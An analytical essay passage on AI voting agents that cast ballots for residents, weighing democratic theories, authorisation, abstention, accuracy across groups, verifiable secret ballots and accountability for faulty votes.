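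Schneier and Sanders also suggest agents that speak for children, animals and future generations, without giving the AI itself a vote. In *The Artificial Voter*, Lebrun asks when AI should have voting power of its own, and lists rights to revocation and justification among the possible requirements. An agent for people not yet born could give reasons, but those people could neither authorise nor dismiss it. If it voted, whoever wrote its instructions would in effect have an extra vote, which is a strong reason to let such agents argue but not vote.

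### If only results matter

An outcome-based view judges a voting procedure only by its results. One version, which Lechterman calls aggregative democracy, holds that political power is legitimate when decisions fairly satisfy people's preferences. An accurate prediction of a person's preferences then counts as much as a ballot marked in person, and a count that ignores nonvoters is worse than one that estimates their views correctly. Lechterman points out that someone who cares only about results would have to hand over all political decisions to an AI that made them better than people do.

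Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, object that there is no collective will for such a system to discover, because what a group wants depends partly on the procedure used to find out. For the nine residents choosing between a park, a library and a pool, for example, plurality selects the park and the Borda count selects the library. Supporters of the outcome-based view can answer by fixing the rule in advance and asking only whether the agents pass the test of outcome equivalence under that rule.

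That answer works, but it creates another difficulty, because if only the result mattered, a city would hardly need agents. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen residents would typically come within 1.6 percentage points of the city's true opinion. In the earlier example, a million agents whose errors had a correlation of just 0.01 were typically off by about four points, even after allowing for their tendency to shrink the majority's lead. Anyone who still wants each resident to have an agent must value something besides the result, most plausibly that each resident has her own vote.

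Lechterman explains that many philosophers value equal political power as part of treating one another as equals. Revel and Pénigaud add that people must be able to see this equality. Everyone can understand that each ballot counts once, but nobody can check whether a language model gave each person's opinion equal weight. They conclude that making AI-generated collective judgements binding would be "profoundly disempowering".

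Their argument is strongest against a system that turns everyone's opinions directly into one decision. Voting agents produce ordinary ballots, which officials can count as usual, and each principal can compare her ballot with her own views. But nobody can see how the agent turned those views into a ballot, and voters can be treated unequally at that step even if the count is correct.

Revel and Pénigaud also fear blind deference. If people believed an AI was wiser than they were, nobody would feel qualified to reject its judgement, and they would stop seeing themselves as people whose own claims count. This is a serious objection to trustees but a weaker one to delegates, because a delegate is wrong whenever it departs from what its principal would have chosen.

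### Voting as an act of judgement

Participatory theorists would object to agents voting for people even if the agents predicted every vote perfectly. Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* describes civic life as taking responsibility with others for shared conditions, and criticizes modern politics for producing decisions rather than citizens. On this view, a vote is a judgement that a person can be asked to defend, and it doesn't exist until she has made it. A criminal trial shows the appeal of this view. Few people would accept a conviction based on a prediction of how the jurors would have voted, however accurate, because the defendant is entitled to the jurors' own judgement.

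The best reply to the participatory view is that people already hand over most political judgements. Lavi observes that voters in a general election delegate their democratic agency to representatives for years at a time. Someone who lets an agent handle forty planning applications so that she can study the proposal to close her daughter's school may exercise more judgement than before. A participatory theorist could answer that choosing a representative is itself a judgement, and that the representative must then defend each decision in public. But choosing an agent is also a judgement, provided that the principal reviews the choice from time to time. The participatory view gives a good reason to reserve some votes for people, but a much weaker one to bar agents from voting on any minor question.

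Lechterman discusses a related argument from autonomy, that people who did not help make the rules they live under may feel alienated from them, even if the rules serve their interests. He leaves open how much weight this deserves, since many people might accept some alienation in return for less injustice. Personal agents should cause less alienation than an AI ruler would, because their votes are still based on what people have told them.

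Schneier and Sanders support the use of agents but take the loss of political skill seriously. They write that society might accept forgetting how to drive once AI drives the cars, but probably wouldn't accept forgetting how to do democracy. People form their preferences partly through education and debate, so someone who skips the debate may have less of a view for her agent to represent. If she then starts to believe the agent's account of what she thinks, she will confirm its mistakes instead of correcting them.

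No one knows how fast this would happen, because personal voting agents are too new for anyone to have followed their users for long. A simple precaution would be for people to cast some votes themselves, just as Sylvia in Grandi's story still votes in person every month. If 300 questions came up in a year and the agent left a random one in twenty to its principal, she would decide 15 herself. Comparing her votes with the agent's predictions would also show how often it was wrong.

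### Participation on paper

Suppose 80 of a town's 1,000 residents vote and agents vote for the other 920. The council could announce a turnout of 100% and claim a stronger mandate than human voters have ever given it. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, describe a similar danger when officials use simulated populations to test policies. Asking a community to comment on finished results is real participation only if the community also helps decide whom to model, which scenarios to run and what to measure.

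Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions:

- **No false neutrality about marginalised groups.** Developers should check a simulation against what members of the group report about their own lives, because official records may reflect past discrimination. They should also state which differences within the group the model can't capture.
- **No simulation without participation.** The people concerned should help to design and test the simulation, see its results in plain language and have a formal opportunity to dispute them.
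- **No simulation without accountability.** The official record should name who made each important choice. The party that commissions a simulation should not control its testing, and people it affects need a way to challenge it.

A personal agent that its principal has instructed and can correct partly meets the second precondition, unlike an agent that a city builds from the profile of someone who never replied. The first precondition is harder to apply. Luo and colleagues would restrict a simulation to groups for which testing is feasible, and state prominently whom it leaves out. That is sensible for research, but if a town did the same with voting agents, the residents who are hardest to predict would get no agent, and they may be the people whom agents were meant to include. The town could avoid this by testing more thoroughly with those residents before offering agents to anyone.

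Many critics would keep AI out of voting but allow it elsewhere in politics. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, oppose using language models in formal decisions, where people with conflicting interests need fair and transparent procedures, but see a role for them in informal public debate. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* argues for AI that helps citizens express themselves over AI that speaks for them. David Altman makes a similar distinction in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* between "Automated Plebiscites" and "Augmented Deliberation". He values citizens' initiatives as safety valves, but fears that AI will make them so cheap and frequent that campaigns replace debate.

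But keeping agents advisory may not be enough. Luo and colleagues warn that even a provisional simulation can gain authority once it enters the policy record, because later decisions refer back to it. If a council followed the agents' advice on every question for five years, the advice would in practice be binding, without any of the protections of a binding vote. The council could at least publish people's own votes separately from those cast by agents. If 60% of the 80 residents opposed a plan that 60% of the agents supported, anyone could see that the result depended on the agents.

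### Authority, scope and the right to abstain

Requiring informed authorisation prevents votes that nobody asked for, such as the agents' votes in the Aarau experiment if they had counted. To be informed, a principal needs to know what the agent has learned about her, which company's model it uses and how often it is wrong on similar questions. Habermolt partly meets this requirement because its users create their own agents, but Low and colleagues note that users need not be aware of most of the deliberations their agents join. The main drawback of requiring authorisation is that few people may give it, as happened in Vanguard's pilot.

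An authorisation should also expire. Suppose one in ten of a person's yes-or-no views reverses each year. An agent that is right about her views 80% of the time at first, and gets no updates from her, will be right only about 60% of the time after five years. There is a precedent in the company law of Delaware, where many large American firms are registered: a shareholder's proxy lapses after three years unless it states a longer period.

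Limiting which votes an agent may cast keeps consent to one kind of vote from being treated as consent to another. LiquidFeedback lets members delegate by subject, while Habermolt's agents can choose their own deliberations. Subject limits can be hard to apply, because a vote on bus routes may also be a vote on taxes. Each limit is also another setting for a busy person to fill in. A town could set a strict default, such as allowing agents to vote only on spending below a certain amount.

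Voters need the right to abstain for strategic reasons as well as for protest. In Italy, a referendum to repeal a law is valid only if a majority of eligible voters take part, so opponents often stay home on purpose. Referendums on labour law and citizenship failed in June 2025 with a turnout of about 30%. Suppose that, of 100 voters, 40 support repeal, 30 oppose it and 30 don't care. If only the supporters vote, turnout is 40% and the referendum fails. If the opponents' agents accurately report their principals' views by voting no, turnout rises to 70% and the law is repealed by 40 votes to 30. Those agents would have helped bring about the repeal their principals oppose.

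An agent therefore has to know both whether its principal wants to vote and how. Habermolt's agents can stay out of deliberations they know too little about, and Blockful's AI delegates can abstain, but neither ability shows that an agent can tell when its principal is abstaining deliberately. Until agents can do this, they should vote only on the kinds of question their principals have chosen in advance, even if turnout stays low.

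### Notice, records and second thoughts

Notifying the principal before an important vote gives her a chance to decide for herself. Habermolt's weekly email comes too late for this, because it is a request to review an action the agent has already taken. A language model chooses which action to show her by comparing actions with the agent's stored memory of her views, so it may miss a mistake about something the memory doesn't contain.

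A voter who spent five minutes on each of 300 notices would spend 25 hours a year on them, compared with one hour if she were notified only about the 12 most important questions. Somebody has to decide which 12 those are, and a published list would be safer than the agent's own judgement. The hardest question is what the agent should do if she doesn't reply. If it votes anyway, notice changes little for people who ignore their email, but if it abstains, turnout will fall in the votes that matter most. When a decision can't easily be reversed, such as selling the town's waterworks, low turnout is the smaller risk, so the agent should abstain.

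A record lets the principal find out why her agent voted as it did. A useful record would list which of her statements the agent relied on and which, if removed, would have changed its vote. A plausible explanation isn't enough, because a language model can supply one even for an arbitrary vote. Habermolt doesn't offer such a record yet, because users can't trace how a passage in the agent's memory affects what it does. Low and colleagues suggest dividing the memory into pieces, each linked to the contributions it shaped. Such a record would take work to build, and its details about someone's politics would make it valuable to thieves and vote buyers.

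Revocation before the count protects a principal who spots a mistake or changes her mind. In France and Britain, people who have appointed a human proxy can already override the appointment by voting in person before the proxy does. Habermolt's users can withdraw an opinion at any time, but fewer than one in ten have ever revised one, so the right to revoke can't make up for poor representation. Late changes also help strategic voters, although sealing all provisional results until voting ends would remove most of that advantage.

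### Equal accuracy

An inaccurate agent gives its principal less than a full vote, because its mistakes help the other side. If its accuracy is q, it is worth 2q − 1 votes to her on average, the same factor by which errors shrink a majority's lead. An agent that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.6 of a vote, and one that is right 70% of the time is worth 0.4, so the first agent's principal has 50% more influence than the second's. Comparable accuracy across groups prevents this inequality, but no existing system can be relied on to provide it. Even the best-informed agents in Park and colleagues' study had gaps of several percentage points.

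How unfair this is depends on whether the people who use agents would otherwise have voted. Someone who would not have voted is better off with 0.4 of a vote than with none, but someone who would have voted in person loses more than half of their vote.

Testing for such gaps requires many people to give up some privacy. For a five-point difference to stand out clearly from chance, about 500 people in each group would have to reveal how they would really vote, as well as their religion, income or whatever else defines the group. Some groups in a small town have too few members for such a test.

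Closing a gap in accuracy between groups is no easier. Longer interviews might help, but they would put the greatest burden on people whom agents already represent badly, some of whom have the least time. Giving extra weight to these people's ballots would restore their average influence, but it would violate one person, one vote and do nothing for the individuals whose agents voted for the side they oppose. Making everyone else's agents less accurate would make the groups equal but help nobody. A town should probably keep agents out of binding votes until they reach a minimum accuracy for every group.

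### A secret ballot that people can check

Secrecy prevents bribery and pressure, but a voter also needs to know that her vote was recorded correctly. Under the Council of Europe's 2017 standards for electronic voting, voters must be able to verify that the system recorded their intention, but the system must not give them proof of their vote that they could show to somebody else.

Agents make ballot secrecy harder to protect because an agent's file on its principal may reveal her vote even if the ballot itself is secret. None of the systems tried so far solves this problem. Habermolt publishes opinions for other agents to read, which suits a discussion but not an election. Running the agent on the principal's own device would keep her file away from the provider, but it would also make the agent harder for outsiders to audit and might require a weaker model.

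Cryptographers have a partial solution to the conflict between secrecy and checking, which a town could adapt for agents. The agent announces its vote to its principal and prepares a sealed ballot. The principal can then either cast the ballot or open it. If she opens it, she sees whether it matches the announcement, but an opened ballot can't count, so the agent must prepare another. Since the agent must seal each ballot before she chooses, it can't cheat only on the ballots she will cast.

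The method protects residents who never check their ballots, even if only a few others do. If people open a random one in ten of the ballots and 100 ballots don't match what the agents announced, the chance that nobody opens any of those 100 is 0.9 to the power of 100, or less than one in 30,000. The method can detect tampering, but not an agent that accurately announces a vote its principal would not have wanted. It also doesn't hide the announcement from someone standing beside the principal, so she would still need a private way to change her instructions afterwards.

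### Someone to answer for a wrong vote

A human proxy who betrays a friend has to face her. When an agent votes wrongly, the provider can blame the principal's vague instructions, the principal can blame the software, and the town can blame both. Revel and Pénigaud argue that a language model can't take responsibility itself, because it has no moral responsibility for what it produces and nothing to lose. That is true, but someone else can still be answerable, as a bank is for its payment software. The town could require providers to answer for faults in the agents, while officials remained responsible for approving the agents and for the count.

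Responsibility is often unclear in existing systems, as the dispute over Event Horizon's switch to agents showed. The accountability rules that Luo and colleagues propose would have helped in that dispute, since they require a record of who made each decision and a way to challenge it. The rules would also slow change and raise costs, and some providers might refuse to offer voting agents if they were liable for mistakes.

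Compensation is also a poor remedy for a lost vote, so somebody must have the power to order a new vote. In the earlier example of a faulty update, 2,080 votes switched sides and the library lost by 160. Each switched ballot changes the margin by two, so any fault that affected more than 80 ballots could have decided the result. The town could use logs to count the agents that had run the faulty version without learning how anyone had voted. That count would be enough to establish that a new vote was needed, even if nobody knew whose votes were wrong.
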